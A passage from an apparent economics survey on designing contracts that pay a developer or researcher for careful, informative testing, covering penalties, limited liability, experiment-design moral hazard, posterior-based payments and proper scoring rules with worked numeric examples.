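| −3 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 759 | 0.02 |

As the cutoff falls, a careful developer becomes less likely to be penalized by mistake. At −3, careless work is 43 times as likely as careful work to trigger the penalty. A careful developer almost always gets the flat fee and bears very little risk, but the penalty is large enough to keep the developer careful. Holmström explains that the principal can keep making the cutoff more lenient and the penalty harsher if there is no limit to how much satisfaction the developer can lose.

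He also calls the example "extremely unrealistic", as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the developer can lose at most 10 before going bankrupt. At a cutoff of −3, careless work then saves it 1 but adds only about 0.013 to its average loss, so it will be careless.

Errors are just as damaging. If one test in 1,000 wrongly records a disastrous score, however carefully the developer worked, then careless work is only 2.3 times as likely as careful work to be penalized, and the average penalty on a careful developer rises from 0.02 to 0.78. The developer will want a higher fee to compensate, and the increase will be larger if it is more risk-averse. It will ask for more even if it only believes that such errors happen.

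The principal also has to know the shape of the distribution far out in the tail, where it will have almost no data. If the scores follow a double exponential distribution, which has fatter tails than a normal distribution, a careless developer is 4.1 times as likely as a careful one to pay the penalty at every cutoff below zero, so making the penalty rarer and harsher gains nothing.

Cutoffs also invite gaming. Holmström gives the example of a salesperson with a monthly target, who may push sales into the next month after reaching the target or falling too far behind to reach it. Similarly, a developer that can watch the scores come in may stop trying once it is safely above the cutoff. A payment proportional to the result avoids this because each extra unit earns the same amount.

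A huge penalty is safest for something that careful work can never produce, such as invented patient records. A careful developer would pay it only if the principal accused them wrongly.

### Losses the developer can't pay for

Some rare failures cost far more than the developer owns. *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) gives a refinery explosion and the bank losses of the financial crisis as examples. It also cites a US Supreme Court ruling that let an industrial polluter use bankruptcy to escape an order to clean up a toxic waste site.

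In this model, a risk-neutral developer with no initial cash runs a project for many years. Carelessness benefits the developer but makes large losses more frequent, and the principal bears those losses. Suppose carelessness is worth $0.5 million a year to the developer and raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 7%. To deter it, a disaster must cost the developer at least $0.5 million/0.05 = $10 million. This is the effort condition again, with the yearly chance of a disaster in place of the chance of failure.

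The developer doesn't have $10 million, so the principal can take away only pay that it has promised but not yet paid. The best contract keeps a running balance of promised pay, which grows as long as nothing goes wrong. The developer receives money only when the balance reaches a threshold. After a disaster, the balance falls by $10 million, and payments stop until it reaches the threshold again.

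If the balance is $25 million when a disaster happens, it falls to $15 million, which is still enough to deter carelessness. If the balance is $15 million, it falls to $5 million, which is too little to deter carelessness at full size, so the principal halves the project. This halves the benefit from cutting corners, and $5 million is then enough. The principal lets the project expand again only after a long enough clean record.

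The developer still earns a rent under this arrangement, because the balance must be at least $10 million whenever the project runs at full size. But the same balance deters carelessness year after year, while separate contracts would each leave a new rent. Delaying payment also has a cost, since Biais and colleagues assume that the developer is more impatient than the principal. They also assume that both sides can commit to the contract, which matters because shrinking a profitable project also hurts the principal.

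### Paying a rare prize

When success is rare, the rent is small, but the prize may be more than the principal can pay. If the prize must be 20.4 times the cost of the test, a $50 million test needs a prize of more than $1 billion. Holmstrom limits payments from above as well as below, since the principal can't pay more than it has. If the principal can pay at most 15 times the cost, a penalty for failure won't make up the difference. The developer would have to owe 5.4 times the cost after each failure, which happens 19 times in 20, so it would refuse. The profit from selling a successful product can provide part of the incentive, but without it the principal can't get the developer to run the test.

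The developer must also believe that the principal will pay. Holmstrom notes that employers keep unwritten promises because they care about their reputation in the labour market. A principal that owes a prize only once in 20 tests has few chances to build that reputation. If the developer sees a 10% chance that the principal will break its promise, the prize must rise to 22.7, and a principal that always pays will then spend an average of 1.13 per test instead of 1.02. The principal could remove this doubt by putting the prize in escrow, but that would tie up 20 times the average payment.

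Long delays add to the cost. In the bonus formula of Jeong and colleagues, the payment grows with the agent's wait and impatience. If the result takes five years and the developer discounts future money at 10% a year, the prize must rise from 20.4 to 32.9. A principal that discounts at 3% then pays an average of 1.42 in today's money.

A small developer may not have the cash to run the test. An investor could lend it the money but would want most of the prize in return, leaving the developer too little reason to work. Laffont and Martimort show that lenders turn down some worthwhile projects when they can't see the borrower's effort. The principal could instead advance the full cost of 1 as a grant. But if a careless developer can keep the unspent money, the principal still has to offer the full prize of 20.4, and its average payment rises to 2.02.

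The principal spends much less by paying directly for costs it can check, such as enrolled patients and laboratory supplies. If these make up 60% of the cost, the prize only has to motivate the developer to spend the remaining 40%, so it falls to 8.2. The average payment, including the checked costs, is then 1.01.

### Choosing the payments

The table gives a starting point for each situation. It assumes that both sides can see the result.

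| Rare result | Developer's finances | Attitude to risk | Payments to start with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Can fund the test | Close to neutral | A large success bonus and nothing for failure |
| Success | Short of cash | Close to neutral | Direct payment of checkable costs and a smaller success bonus |
| Success | Either | Averse | The same, with some of the bonus on a more common result if careful work makes it much likelier |
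| Failure | Can pay the penalty | Close to neutral | A modest payment for success and a fixed penalty for failure |
| Failure | Can pay the penalty | Averse | A nearly flat fee and a penalty if an investigation finds a lapse |
| Failure | Can't pay, but works for the principal repeatedly | Either | Deferred pay that shrinks after a failure |
| Failure | Can't pay and works only once | Either | A large success bonus if avoiding failure is worth the rent, and otherwise no contract for careful work |

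## Making the developer choose an informative test

So far the principal has chosen the test and worried only about careless work. If the developer chooses the test, it may work carefully but pick one so easy to pass that the principal learns very little.

### Why pass-or-fail pay favours easy tests

Suppose 30 of every 100 products like this one are sound. A hard test passes exactly those 30. An easy test passes them too, along with 50 of the 70 flawed ones, so its success rate is 80%. The hard test costs the developer 1 more to run. The principal can see whether the product passed, but not which test the developer ran.

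On average, the contract pays f + 0.8(s − f) under the easy test and f + 0.3(s − f) under the hard one. The developer will choose the hard test only if this raises its average pay by at least 1, which means

−0.5(s − f) ≥ 1, or f ≥ s + 2.

So the principal has to pay at least 2 more for failure than for success. Any success bonus makes the easy test more attractive. With the spread of 3.33 that made careful work worthwhile in the running example, the developer is 2.67 better off choosing the easy test.

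But if failure pays more than success, the developer gains by running the easy test, sabotaging it (for example, by letting vaccine doses get warm) and collecting f for certain. If f is exactly s + 2, an honest hard test pays f − 0.6 on average and costs 1 more, so sabotage leaves the developer 1.6 better off. Raising f widens this gap. If the developer cares only about the contract, no choice of s and f will make it run the hard test honestly.

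The developer's own profit from the product can change this. Suppose a sound product earns the developer V on the market and a flawed one earns nothing. This profit discourages sabotage, which gives up a 30% chance of earning V. It gives the developer no reason to prefer the hard test to the easy one, since both let all 30 sound products through. The developer still prefers the hard test to the easy one if f is at least s + 2, and prefers it to sabotage if f is at most s + V − 3.33. Both conditions can hold if V is at least 5.33. If V is 8, for example, the principal can pay from 2 to 4.67 more for failure than for success.

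Earning the same profit v from every pass, perhaps because buyers can't tell the tests apart and the flaws never come to light, doesn't solve the problem. The developer would then choose the hard test over the easy one only if f were at least s + 2 + v, and over sabotage only if f were at most s + v − 3.33. No contract can meet both conditions, however large v is. In general, a contract can get the developer to choose the hard test here only if passing it is worth at least 3.33 more to the developer, outside the contract, than passing the easy one. The 3.33 is the hard test's extra cost of 1 divided by its 30% chance of passing.

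### Entrepreneurs who avoid killer experiments

*Moral Hazard in Experiment Design* (Bolton, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same conflict between a venture capitalist and a scientist who has founded a company. The investor pays for an early experiment and will pay for full development only if the technology passes. The investor wants a "killer experiment", one that rarely passes a bad technology or fails a good one. But the founder designs the experiment, and the investor can check the result but not the details of the design. Their interests conflict because the founder enjoys the research and has to stop if the experiment fails. This is true even though neither side knows more than the other about whether the technology works, and the founder doesn't shirk or steal.

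To see how much damage this can do, suppose the technology has a 20% chance of being viable. It is worth 100 if viable and nothing otherwise. Development costs 30, the experiment costs 2, and the founder values continuing the research at 1. A good design passes 90% of viable technologies and fails 90% of unviable ones. The founder can also quietly choose a lenient design that passes 90% of viable technologies but fails only 30% of unviable ones.

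With the good design, 26% of technologies pass and the investor gains 8.2 on average. With the lenient design, 74% pass and the investor loses 6.2 on average, because it spends money developing so many bad technologies. The investor knows the founder will prefer the lenient design, so it refuses to fund the experiment, even though a good experiment would have been well worth its cost.

Giving the founder a larger share of the company, the usual remedy, fails here because shares pay off only if the technology is viable, and a viable technology is equally likely to pass under both designs. Catching more duds doesn't make the founder's shares more valuable, but it makes the research more likely to stop. This is true however large the founder's stake is, because the founder pays none of the development cost. Bolton and colleagues conclude that the investor might as well offer no shares.

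They find an exception when the same improvement reduces both kinds of error. Their example is a sharper camera, which makes it easier to confirm either that a chemical reaction happened or that it didn't. The founder may then accept catching more duds to avoid missing a viable technology. If each extra percentage point of viable technologies passed comes with 0.9 points more duds caught, a stake of 2.6% is enough in the example above. The opposite case is an experiment whose temperature the founder can set. If heat makes the reaction more likely whether or not the technology is viable, a hotter experiment fails fewer viable technologies but also catches fewer duds. No payment can then achieve the lowest rate of both errors.

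Bolton and colleagues' main remedy is to pay the founder for a failed experiment. If the payment is exactly 1, the founder loses nothing when the research stops and is willing to run the good design. The investor pays 0.74 on average and still gains 7.46.

If the payment is less than 1, the founder still prefers the lenient design. If it is more than 1 and the founder has no shares, the founder would rather fail and will choose a design that fails more viable technologies. Bolton and colleagues warn about this, although they state their formal condition as a payment of at least 1. Their formula for the founder's payoff shows that only a payment of exactly 1 works when the two error rates can vary separately.

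By the same formula, combining the failure payment with a small stake makes the contract more robust. A stake of 1% is worth 1 to the founder if the technology is viable and gets developed. With that stake, the founder strictly prefers the good design for any failure payment between 1 and 2. At a payment of 1.5, the investor still gains 6.91. The stake stops the founder from failing good technologies, and the failure payment stops it from passing bad ones, much as V and f did in the hard-test example.

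The investor could also ask an outsider, such as a university, to vouch for the design. The check can be imperfect. In the example, the investor breaks even once it can be sure that the experiment catches 56% of duds.

Some evidence suggests that start-ups run lenient tests. Bolton and colleagues cite Guedj and Scharfstein, who found in 2004 that start-ups were more likely than mature firms to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II. The start-ups' drugs then had less promising Phase II results and were less likely to reach Phase III. This fits the model, but a start-up with only one drug might also advance it after a sound trial with a discouraging result.

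An easy test can also be the more informative one if the principal wants to learn something else. Bolton and colleagues consider several ventures that share a general technology but apply it differently. A strict experiment fails if either the general technology or the application is faulty, so a failure doesn't show which. A lenient experiment that overlooks faults in the application shows everyone whether the general technology works. A planner would prefer the lenient experiment if enough other ventures depend on that result.

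### Paying for the strength of the evidence

In the first example, a pass on the easy test raises the probability that the product is sound from 30% to only 37.5%, while a pass on the hard test raises it to 100%. A pass-or-fail contract pays the same for either pass. If the principal can inspect the design and the data, it can calculate the posterior and base the payment on it. The developer then earns nothing by sabotaging a test, because a sabotaged test leaves the posterior at 30%.

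This requires a posterior that both sides can verify. If the principal can't check the results, it needs a different kind of contract. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* points out that the principal can't get the developer to learn anything unless it has informative evidence of its own to write into that contract.

The simplest way to pay for a posterior x is along a straight line, a + bx. For example, the principal could pay $1 million for each percentage point of confidence in the product after the test. This sounds like a strong incentive, but it is none at all. Suppose a test produces the posteriors x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on. Its average payment is

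q₁(a + bx₁) + q₂(a + bx₂) + … = a + b(q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ + …) = a + b × prior,

because the average posterior always equals the prior. Every test therefore has the same average payment, and so does running no test. If the prior is 30%, the developer can expect $30 million either way. Since informative tests cost money, it will run none, which is a corner solution. Youmbi Fotso, Chen and Zhu (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion*, call such payoffs "Bayes-linear" and use the fact that they never affect how the intermediary ranks tests.

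The affine contracts in the earlier sections motivated the developer because careful work changed the average result. A developer can raise its chance of passing by working harder or picking an easier test, but it can't raise the average posterior, so a payment that is affine in the posterior gives it no reason to choose an informative test. The payments have to curve upwards on either side of the prior, so that the developer earns more for strong evidence in either direction.

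### What evidence costs

How sharply the payments should curve depends on what evidence costs the developer. Many models measure this cost by entropy, which is a measure of uncertainty. If the probability of a danger is x, its entropy is

H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x).

Entropy is zero when the danger is certain or impossible, and peaks at 0.69 when its probability is 50%. A test costs k times the average fall in entropy, where k is the price per unit. A test that settles the question for certain therefore costs 0.69k when the prior probability of danger is 50%, but only 0.20k when it is 5%, because there is less uncertainty to remove.

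Entropy is one of a family of cost functions that assign a cost to each posterior and average these costs. Yoder notes that such costs can arise in several ways, for example when a researcher watches noisy evidence build up and decides when to stop. In practice, a developer could choose its posteriors the same way, by testing until the probability of danger either rises to 50% or falls to 1%.

A chart shows which posteriors the developer will choose. Its horizontal axis is the posterior x, and its curve plots the payment at x minus that posterior's share of the cost, k(H(prior) − H(x)). A test with two possible results corresponds to two points on this curve. The height of the straight line between them at the prior is the developer's average payoff, so the developer wants the pair whose line is highest there. Yoder proves that a pair is optimal exactly when the line through its points is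 nowhere below the curve. A ruler lowered onto the curve from above and tilted until it is as low as possible at the prior touches the curve at an optimal pair.

Without payments, the curve is strictly concave, so a straight line resting on top of it at the prior touches it nowhere else, and the developer runs no test. Adding a payment of a + bx leaves the curve strictly concave, so the developer still runs no test. To get a test, the principal has to raise the curve at particular points until the line rests on those points instead.

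### The cheapest payments

Tilting the curve raises or lowers every test's payoff by the same amount, so it doesn't change the developer's choice. It is convenient to tilt the unpaid curve until it is level at the prior, with a height of zero there. Every other posterior then lies below zero by k times

D(x) = x ln(x/μ) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − μ)),

where μ is the prior. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. It is zero at the prior and grows as the posterior moves away in either direction.

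The cheapest contract fills these gaps exactly, paying kD(x) for each posterior the principal wants and nothing for any other. The wanted posteriors then have a height of zero, the same as the prior, and all the others are lower. A ruler lying flat at zero touches the wanted posteriors, so the developer can't do better than the test that produces them. The average payment equals the cost of the test, because the tilt averages out to zero. No contract can be cheaper, since the developer would refuse to test at a loss. The principal never has to charge the developer, because the divergence is never negative.

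Rappoport and Somma derived this kind of payment rule in 2017. As Yoder describes it, the principal reimburses the developer for the cost attached to the result, adjusted by the line tangent to the cost curve at the prior. According to Whitmeyer and Zhang, Rappoport and Somma showed that a principal that can contract on the posterior pays a risk-neutral developer no more than if it could watch the testing, even when it can't charge penalties. The principal must know the developer's costs, however, and needs a different contract if they are private.

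### Testing for a rare danger

Suppose a product has a 5% chance of hiding a serious danger. The principal wants a test in which a failure (an alarming result) raises this probability to 50% and a success (a clean result) lowers it to 1%. For the average probability to stay at 5%, the test must produce a failure 0.04/0.49 = 8.2% of the time.

The divergences are

- alarming: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.95) = 1.151 − 0.321 = 0.830
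- clean: 0.01 ln(0.01/0.05) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.95) = −0.016 + 0.041 = 0.025

The average payment is therefore 0.082 × 0.830k + 0.918 × 0.025k = 0.09k. If k is $10 million, the developer receives $8.3 million for an alarming result and $250,000 for a clean one, or about $900,000 on average.

The principal could also tie all the money to one result. The table compares the cheapest contracts that still get the developer to run the same test. The figures come from the formulas above, not from a published example.

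| Results that carry money | Payment if alarming | Payment if clean | Average payment | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.83k | 0.025k | 0.09k | 0 |
| Alarming only | 1.61k | 0 | 0.13k | 0.04k |
| Clean only | 0 | 0.64k | 0.59k | 0.49k |

With only one payment, the ruler must touch the dome at the unpaid result, which requires it to have the same slope as the dome there. It then passes above zero at the prior, and its height there is the developer's rent. The payment is k times the divergence of the paid result from the unpaid one, rather than from the prior. For the alarming result, that divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) = 1.61.

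The principal can't avoid the rent by paying less, because the developer would then run a weaker test. If an alarming result pays k and a clean one nothing, the developer stops looking once the probability of danger has fallen to 3.5%, and it raises the alarm only 3% of the time. A success bonus that pays 0.1k for a clean result and nothing for an alarming one can still buy convincing clean results, but the alarms are almost useless, because the developer raises one about a third of the time and the chance of danger after an alarm is only 13%.

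Paying for both results is even more useful when the principal wants stronger evidence. If a clean result has to lower the probability of danger to 0.1% instead of 1%, the average payment is 0.12k when the principal pays for both results and 0.27k when it pays only for the alarming one. As the target approaches zero, a payment made only for the alarming result has to grow without limit.

The ranking stays the same if the cost is instead k times the average squared distance between the posterior and the prior, which belongs to the same family as the entropy cost. The average payment is then 0.018k when both results are paid for, 0.020k when only the alarming one is, and 0.22k when only the clean one is. Paying only for alarming results is now almost as cheap as paying for both, while paying only for clean results costs about 12 times as much as paying for both.

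Here the developer earns 33 times as much for a failure as for a success, whereas the best contract in the earlier rare-failure case charged for failure. The contracts differ because careful work prevented failures in that case, while careful testing here uncovers a danger that already exists. If the developer can also affect how dangerous the product is, a large payment for failures could reward it for building a dangerous one. The principal should then use this kind of contract only with an independent tester.

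Overestimating k is also safer than underestimating it. If the principal sets both payments 10% too high, the developer still runs the intended test and keeps a rent of 0.009k, but if both are 10% too low, the developer runs no test.

### Telling a bad result from a disastrous one

If every alarm pays the same, the developer has no reason to find out how serious the danger is. *Ignoring The Left Tail* (Kishore and Ravi, 2024) studies a similar problem in finance. An agent chooses between a conventional asset and a new one, such as the mortgage-based securities of the 2000s, and can investigate the new one first at a cost measured by entropy. Limited liability rules out negative pay. The best contract pays the agent nothing if the new asset's cash flow is below a cutoff and an increasing amount above it. The agent makes no effort to distinguish a mild loss from a ruinous one because both pay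 zero.

Kishore and Ravi suggest that this is why talented investors miss the risk of a crash. They cite research showing that mid-level securitization managers were unaware of the problems in the housing market. But overconfidence could also explain why the managers were unaware, so the research doesn't show that their pay was to blame.

A principal that can verify the posterior can pay for the distinction. Suppose the 5% chance of danger consists of a 4% chance of a mild problem and a 1% chance of a lethal one. The principal wants each alarm to show which problem is likelier:

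| Result | No danger | Mild problem | Lethal problem | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild alarm | 50% | 48% | 2% | 0.89k |
| Lethal alarm | 50% | 5% | 45% | 1.40k |

The payments come from the same formula, with one term for each of the three possibilities, and the developer still earns 0.025k for a clean result. The average payment rises only slightly, from 0.09k to 0.10k, because the developer has to look into the type of danger only when it finds signs of danger.

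### Pay that follows the decision

A principal may find it easier to base the payments on what somebody does with the result. Whitmeyer and Zhang give the example of headhunters. Firms often pay a headhunter a share of a candidate's salary, but only if they hire the candidate. In the model of Youmbi Fotso and colleagues, the payments to an intermediary such as a credit rating agency or an AI auditor can depend only on what the recipient of the information does. They find that even with no limit on the payments, it may be impossible to get the intermediary to choose some tests.

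The rare-danger example shows one way this can happen. Suppose a regulator blocks the product if the probability of danger is at least 20%, and the developer has no stake in the decision except its pay. If the contract pays more when the regulator releases the product, the developer runs no test, because the regulator would already release it at the initial probability of 5%. If the contract pays more when the regulator blocks the product, the developer chooses a test whose alarms raise the probability to exactly 20%. Alarms that raised it to 50% would earn no more, and the developer could produce fewer of them for the same cost. If a clean result lowers the probability to 1%, the chosen test raises an alarm 21% of the time, and four in five alarms are false. No pair of payments for release and blocking can get the developer to run a test whose alarms raise the probability to 50%.

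The principal should pay only for evidence at least as strong as it wants, even if weaker evidence would change the decision. In the example, it can pay 0.83k for any result that puts the danger at 50% or more, 0.025k for any result that puts it at 1% or less, and nothing in between. The developer gains nothing by going past either threshold, so it stops testing when it reaches one.

### When the developer has no reason to prefer the right test

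Under the cheapest contract, the developer's expected payoff is zero whether it runs the test the principal wants, runs no test or refuses the contract. Economists say that a contract weakly implements a test if running it is one of the developer's best choices, and uniquely implements the test if running it is the only best choice. Youmbi Fotso and colleagues use weak implementation. The earlier sections also used it by assuming that an indifferent developer does what the principal wants.

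Weak implementation can be a very limited guarantee. If the principal paid kD(x) for every posterior, not just the two it wants, the developer would net exactly zero from every test. The contract would then weakly implement every test, and the developer could pick any of them.

When the principal wants only two posteriors, it can fix the problem easily. In the rare-danger example, the principal can add 0.01k to both payments and pay nothing for other posteriors. The developer then earns 0.01k from the test the principal wants and less from anything else.

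This fix doesn't work for the three-posterior test in *Contracting for Information* (Wang, 2026). In the paper's example, the principal chooses among two opposing policies and a safe option, and the right choice depends on whether a new vaccine works, which has a prior probability of 50%. The principal also wants the researcher to invest in cheaper methods beforehand, and the terms that encourage this can limit how much information the principal buys from a researcher whose costs turn out to be high. A little evidence is useless because the principal would still choose the safe option, so the principal prefers a substantial test some of the time. For a range of investment costs, the best test has three possible posteriors, 19%, 50% and 81%, and no test with only two does as well.

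The middle posterior is halfway between the other two and equal to the prior, so this test is a mixture of a 19%-or-81% test and no test. The researcher will choose the mixture only if both parts are equally profitable, in which case it would be just as willing to always run the 19%-or-81% test or never run it. Raising the payment for the outer results makes it always run that test, and raising the payment for the middle result makes it run none. Wang concludes that payments based on the posterior can't uniquely implement such a test, although they may weakly implement it. Paying the same for all three results can't even weakly implement it, because the researcher would save money by running no test and still collect the payment.

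Wang avoids the problem by assuming that the principal can check the study protocol and pay for the whole experiment instead of its result. If the principal can check only the result but knows the researcher's costs, it can do the mixing itself. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that a principal can randomize between contracts that each ask for a simpler test. Here, a principal that wanted the full test half the time could toss a coin and commission the 19%-or-81% test only on heads.

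## Paying for a report that cannot be checked at once

In the last section, every contract that secured a strong test required the principal to check the evidence itself, which it often can't do. Whitmeyer and Zhang give the example of a football scout who writes of a young player, "He is always where he should be." The club can't verify this claim, but it will eventually see how good the player is. A principal in this position can still buy information if the payment depends on both the report and what happens later.

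Suppose the developer says either "dangerous" or "safe", and everyone later learns which was true. If no one ever learned the truth, the developer would give whichever answer paid more.

### A menu of reports

Each report sets what the developer will be paid if the product proves dangerous and what it will be paid if the product proves safe. For example, reporting "dangerous" might pay $8 million if the product proves dangerous and nothing otherwise, while reporting "safe" might pay $2 million if it proves safe and nothing otherwise. A developer that thinks the chance of danger is x expects $8x million from the first report and $2(1 − x) million from the second. Because these expected payments are affine in x, each report is an affine contract on the later truth, and the two reports form a menu.

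On a chart with x along the bottom, the first line rises and the second falls, and they cross at x = 20%, where both equal 1.6. The developer does better by saying "safe" below 20% and "dangerous" above it, so the most it can expect follows the falling line and then the rising one. This V shape is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the V never passes below it. Taking the highest of several straight lines at each x always gives a convex shape, however many reports the menu contains.

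Convexity makes information valuable to the developer. Suppose the developer initially sees a 20% chance of danger and can run a test that has a one-in-three chance of raising this estimate to 50% and otherwise lowers it to 5%. At 50% it reports "dangerous" and expects $4 million, while at 5% it reports "safe" and expects $1.9 million. It therefore expects an average of $2.6 million with the test, compared with $1.6 million without it, so it will run the test if doing so costs less than $1 million.

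The developer gains from the test only if the result could change its report. If it starts by estimating the risk at 10% and the test can only move that estimate to 5% or 15%, it will report "safe" either way, so the test is worth nothing to it.

Such a menu is equivalent to a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the forecast and what then happens, and it is proper if the forecaster can't expect to earn more by misstating its belief. Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022) explain the link in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*. Since the developer's choice from the menu depends on its belief, the principal can ask for the belief instead and apply the pair of payments the developer would have chosen. In the example, any stated probability above 20% would earn 8 if the product proves dangerous.

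Conversely, a scoring rule is a menu with one pair of payments for each possible forecast. For example, if a developer states a probability of danger r, a quadratic rule pays 1 − 2(1 − r)² if the product proves dangerous and 1 − 2r² if it proves safe. A developer that believes the probability is 20% expects 0.68 if it reports 20%, but only 0.60 if it reports zero. The expected payment for each forecast is again a straight line when plotted against the developer's belief, but there are now so many lines that the highest of them trace a smooth curve instead of a V.

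### What a menu can buy

Whitmeyer and Zhang show that a menu can get the developer to run any test and report the result honestly, as long as no result has to be completely certain. This is much better than the pass-or-fail contracts, which often couldn't get the developer to run an informative test at any price.

The test that the principal wants determines how much more a right report must earn than a wrong one. If the product is dangerous, a slightly better test lets the developer say "dangerous" more often and "safe" less often. Each time a report switches from wrong to right, the developer gains the difference between the two payments. At the target test, the gain from testing slightly better must equal the extra cost, or the developer would test a little more or a little less. The same reasoning applies if the product is safe, so each state has its own required payment difference.

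Under the entropy cost, with k as the price of removing uncertainty, the gaps are

- if the product is dangerous: k ln(x_D/x_S)
- if the product is safe: k ln((1 − x_S)/(1 − x_D)),

where x_D and x_S are the chances of danger after a "dangerous" and a "safe" report. Both gaps grow as the reports become more convincing. The first becomes infinite as x_S approaches zero, which is why the principal can't buy certainty.

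The principal can still choose the level of pay in each state. Cutting both payments for a dangerous product by the same amount doesn't change the developer's behavior, because the developer can't change whether the product is dangerous. The cheapest contract therefore lowers pay in each state as far as the liability floor and the developer's willingness to sign allow.

### The rare danger again

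In the earlier example, the product has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and the principal wants a test that either raises this to 50% or lowers it to 1%. The gaps are k ln(50) = 3.91k if the danger is real and k ln(1.98) = 0.68k if it isn't. The table shows three contracts with these gaps.

| | "Dangerous", and it is | "Dangerous", but it isn't | "Safe", but it isn't | "Safe", and it is | Average pay | Rent |
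|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 3.91k | 0 | 0 | 0.68k | 0.78k | 0.69k |
| False-alarm penalty | 3.91k | −0.68k | 0 | 0 | 0.13k | 0.04k |
| Both penalties | 2.30k | −0.64k | −1.61k | 0.04k | 0.09k | 0 |

The first contract is the corner solution that Whitmeyer and Zhang derive for a developer that can't pay penalties and has no profitable alternative. It pays nothing for a wrong report and exactly the gap for a correct one. The developer correctly reports "dangerous" 4.1% of the time and "safe" 90.9% of the time, so the average payment is 0.16k + 0.62k = 0.78k. If k is $10 million, the principal pays $7.8 million for a test that costs about $900,000.

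Most of the money pays for correct "safe" reports, which are easy to make. A developer that never tests and always reports "safe" is right 95% of the time and earns 0.65k on average. The principal therefore has to pay a developer that does test at least that much on average, plus the cost of testing.

In the second contract, the principal pays nothing for "safe" and charges 0.68k for a false alarm. This lowers both payments for a safe product by 0.68k, so the developer runs the same test. Because 95% of products are safe, the average payment falls by 0.65k, to 0.13k. This is the same average as when the principal could verify the evidence and paid only for alarming results. An alarm is right half the time, so it earns the developer (3.91k − 0.68k)/2 = 1.61k on average, as in that case.

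Here, the penalty for false alarms only replaces a reward for saying "safe" and is not a way to discourage warnings. But the developer must be able to pay it. At k = $10 million, the developer owes $6.8 million after a false alarm, which happens with about 4% of products.

The third contract also penalizes missed dangers, and it removes the rent completely. It uses a logarithmic scoring rule, in which each payment is k times the logarithm of the report's probability for the true state divided by that state's prior probability. For example, a correct alarm pays k ln(0.5/0.05) = 2.30k. The penalty for a missed danger is large, but it saves the principal only another 0.04k because missed dangers are rare and only 5% of products are dangerous.

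### When the developer has other options

Economists call the cost the principal would pay if it could watch the testing the first-best cost. A risk-neutral developer with no liability floor can always be hired at this cost, as the third contract shows. With a floor of zero, Whitmeyer and Zhang find that the principal can still reach it if the developer could earn enough elsewhere. With two states, the condition is that v/k is at least as large as both

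x_D c′(x_D) − c(x_D) − μc′(μ) and (1 − μ)c′(μ) − c(x_S) − (1 − x_S)c′(x_S).

Here v is what the developer could earn elsewhere, μ is the prior, and c is the cost curve, which is zero at the prior. Under the entropy cost, the two expressions become ln((1 − μ)/(1 − x_D)) and ln(μ/x_S). In the example these are 0.64 and 1.61, the same as the two penalties in the third contract.

The principal has to add v, the income the developer gives up, to every payment to get the developer to sign. If v is at least 1.61k, or $16.1 million, the developer no longer owes the principal money even after a missed danger. The principal then pays 1.70k on average, which only covers the cost of testing and the lost income.

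The condition is strict because Whitmeyer and Zhang let the developer run the test, see the result and leave without reporting. In one of their examples, the developer could earn 0.65 elsewhere, and the principal offers payments meant to buy a test that moves the probability of one state from 60% to either 25% or 75%. The developer would also net 0.65 from running that test and reporting honestly. But it can net 0.66 by running a cheaper test that moves the probability to either 52% or 77%, reporting only at 77% and leaving for its other job at 52%. If the developer in the rare-danger example couldn't leave after testing, the principal would reach the first-best cost once v was 0.69k, instead of 1.61k.

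A risk-averse developer always costs more than this, and the first contract would be especially risky for it. If k is $10 million, the developer has about a 4% chance of earning $39 million.

### Developers with only one test to run

The no-penalties contract is expensive partly because the developer can choose any test it likes. Papireddygari and Waggoner study a developer that can only choose whether to run one particular test. The cheapest menu without penalties still pays only if the named state occurs, but each payment is inversely proportional to that state's prior probability. Dangerous products are 19 times rarer than safe ones here, so a correct "dangerous" report earns 19 times as much as a correct "safe" one.

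If the only available test is the one the principal wants, this means paying 2.34k for a correct alarm and 0.12k for a correct "safe" report. The average payment is 0.21k instead of 0.78k. A developer that hasn't run the test expects 0.12k from either report, so guessing earns it as little as possible.

The principal should be sure that there is only one test. The gap formulas imply that a developer free to choose its test under these payments would raise the alarm a third of the time, and that the chance of danger after an alarm would be only 13%.

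Shao and Fang (2025), in *Incentivizing Truth Exploration and Honest Reporting*, consider a search that finds either the truth or nothing, where more effort makes success more likely. The best contract again pays only when the report matches the truth. A developer whose search fails names whichever state has the higher expected payment instead of reporting the failure.

Suppose a search costs 1 and finds the truth 80% of the time, and the chance of danger is again 5%. The cheapest contract pays 25 for a correct "dangerous" report and 1.32 for a correct "safe" one. After a failed search, the developer expects to earn 1.25 from either report, so the principal can choose which one the developer makes by paying slightly more for it. A cautious regulator might choose "dangerous", but most of the reports made after failed searches would then be false.

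### Noisy evidence

The principal may never learn the whole truth, or may learn it too late. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* gives the example of a consultant who predicts how profitable a product will be in the long run. The firm has to pay the consultant before anyone knows, so it bases the payment on early sales and customer satisfaction. The paper shows that, with two states, even slightly informative evidence of this kind is enough to buy any test, though the payments have to be larger.

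In the rare-danger example, suppose the principal sees only a year of accident figures, which look bad for 90% of dangerous products and 10% of safe ones. The cheapest contract without penalties then pays 4.49k when bad figures follow an alarm and 1.26k when good figures follow a "safe" report. The average payment rises from 0.78k to 1.21k. If the figures look bad for 70% of dangerous products and 30% of safe ones, the average payment is 2.94k, more than 30 times the cost of the test. Payments rise because the developer often earns money for a wrong report that matches the figures, so the principal has to pay more for right reports to keep the same gap between the two.

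Without a liability floor, noisy evidence doesn't raise the average payment to a risk-neutral developer, but it makes the penalties larger. With the 70% figures, the developer would owe 2.85k when the evidence contradicted an alarm, compared with 0.64k for a false alarm if the truth could be observed.

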